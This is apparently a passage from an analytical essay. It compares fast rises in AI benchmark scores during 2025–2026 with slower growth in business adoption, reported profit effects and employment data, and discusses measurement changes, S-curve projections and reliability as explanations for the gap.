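On the social side, the longest official American series comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, which also covers a firm that uses a chatbot only for its accounts. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the series, keeps the two versions separate so that nobody mistakes the jump between them for growth.

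The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9 per cent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption in June was in line with that. After the wording of the survey question changed, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May. Someone who missed the change in wording would think that adoption had doubled in six months and then nearly stopped growing.

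Counting firms also gives a tiny shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. Individuals adopted AI faster still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of people in another survey were using generative AI for work in November 2025. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million that October. None of these figures distinguishes between using AI to rewrite an email and using it to reorganise a department.

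The consultancy McKinsey surveys companies about their use of AI and its results. Its 2026 survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But across all respondents, only 12 per cent were doing so in IT and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

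In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say that AI has made them personally more productive. The share who report any effect on their company's profit before interest and tax has hardly changed since 2025. ITPro gives 37 per cent for both years, while IT Brief Australia gave 39 per cent for 2025. These figures reflect managers' opinions rather than audited accounts, but managers who had bought an AI system would normally have some reason to exaggerate its benefits.

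Employment should be closer to what people mean by social change, but the evidence is disputed. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update put these workers' employment 19 per cent below that of their peers. Others point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and that technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the overall mix of occupations by late 2025. The Stanford and Yale findings can both be true, because a fall in hiring for one age group in some jobs may be too small to show up in national totals.

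### The two sets side by side

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | About 2.3 hours (GPT-5, August) | About a working week (November, new tasks, second-hand figure) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July) | 97.6% (September, corrected set) |
| ARC-AGI-3, common harness | Not yet released | 0.5% (March), 62.7% (September) |
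| US firms using AI | About 9% (June, old question) | Just over 21% (second quarter, new question) |
| Large companies expanding use of AI agents | 27% (mid-year) | 40% (May–June) |
| Companies reporting a profit effect | 37% or 39% (mid-year) | 37% (May–June) |

Over these months, scores on the mathematics and puzzle tests rose much faster than the share of firms using AI, and the share reporting a profit effect barely changed. The difference is real, but we can't use it to calculate how many times faster capability is changing than society, because the measures have different units.

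A test score also rises faster if the problems are all about equally hard. If a high jumper were tested on twenty bars between 1.80 and 1.85 metres, an improvement of five centimetres could take her score from 0 to 100 per cent. If the bars were spread between one metre and two, the same improvement would let her clear only about one more bar. Researchers tend to write new tests just beyond what current models can do, which makes a sudden rise more likely.

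The capability rows cover the approach to human level, or at most the first stretch past it in a few fields. METR's measure can't go much further, because nobody can time an expert on a task that no expert can finish. One ARC-AGI-3 measure can, because it counts actions. GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human solvers, on average, and a later model could need fewer still. But beating people at puzzles is a much smaller achievement than outclassing every living scientist, which AI does in the fast-jump world during the week from 1 to 8 March.

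The adoption rows have the opposite weakness, because they could reach their maximum even if society changed little. A factory owner who replaced his steam engine with one large motor had adopted electricity, but his machines stayed where they were.

### A lag, or an early stage?

More would have attributed the gap between the two halves of the table to slow organisations, and Finney would have expected the gap to cause "social shear". If they were right, a better model should have little immediate effect on how many firms use AI.

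Firms' forecasts support this. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, covered by TechInformed, compares how many firms expected to use AI in six months with how many then did. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use it, and in the second quarter of 2026 a little over 21 per cent reported doing so. Meanwhile, METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon rose from about five hours to at least sixteen, but there was no obvious surge in AI use beyond what managers had planned.

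Alternatively, adoption may be at the beginning of an S-shaped curve, like mobile phones in the 1980s in Sandberg's example. If the share of firms using AI rises from 18 to 21 per cent in half a year and then follows a standard S-curve, it would reach half by late 2029 and four-fifths by the middle of 2033. If the starting share was actually 17 per cent, it would reach half about a year sooner. With the 18 per cent start, the share would rise by less than ten percentage points even in the fastest year. An ordinary S-curve therefore allows adoption to speed up later, but not nearly enough for a transformation within weeks.

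For social change to become that fast, something has to make the curve steeper. One candidate is AI that speeds up its own development. METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic, judged by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mainly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that even Ajeya Cotra, who is alarmed by the trend, wants far more evidence. Even if the finding is correct, it covers only the speed of capability gains. Firms might adopt better models sooner, or they might fall further behind.

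A better reason to expect a sudden change is reliability. The newsletter fasterplease argued in May, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, that a new record for autonomous work would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Their caution is understandable. In the simplified METR formula with *b* at 1, a model with a forty-hour horizon succeeds 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. A company that can't accept more than one failure in a hundred could use the model only for tasks that short.

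Some of the apparent social lag may therefore be due to unreliable AI. This would favour the early-stage reading, because companies that are waiting for reliability could move quickly once they had it, as some programmers did when a better model made Claude Code more useful. But the software company that doubled its output still had people waiting for code reviews, and even with reliable AI, a hospital would still have to get its new scanners approved and installed. The Census Bureau's regular surveys could help separate the two explanations. If a much more dependable model came out and adoption then far exceeded firms' six-month plans, reliability had probably been the main obstacle. If adoption kept matching the plans, More's explanation would look more likely.
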